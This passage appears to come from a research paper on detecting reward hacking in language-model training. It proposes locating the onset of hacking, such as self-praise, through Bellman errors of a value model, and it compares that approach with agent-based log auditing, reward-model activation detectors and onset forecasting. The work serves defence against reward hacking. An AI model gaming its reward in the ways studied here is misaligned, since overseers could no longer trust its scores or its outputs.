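The location of the errors may be more informative than their total. If a frozen value model was exact for the old policy, its Bellman errors can appear only at prefixes where the new policy behaves differently. The largest errors could help a human reader find the sentence where the self-praise starts. Researchers could also retrain a second value model at every checkpoint. In theory, this model should pass the consistency check throughout training, except perhaps while the policy is changing too fast for retraining to track.

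A consistency check would compete with other methods of detecting reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the clean scores. It found all six starts, with errors totaling 120 training steps. Monitors that judged each training step separately missed three of the six. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector on the reward model's internal activity, using answers from a policy meant to find weaknesses in that reward model.

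Six runs are also too few to measure how early a check gives warning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) found that the start of detectable hacking in coding tasks varies substantially even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts the median start for a new recipe with a relative error of 11.3%. Because that forecast is available before training begins, a check that needs a value model and extra sampling should at least improve on it.

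*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in text-based games so that a program can label each attempt by whether the model used one. An auditor could then compare Bellman errors in attempts with and without hacking by the same policy, which would avoid confusing hacking with general improvement.
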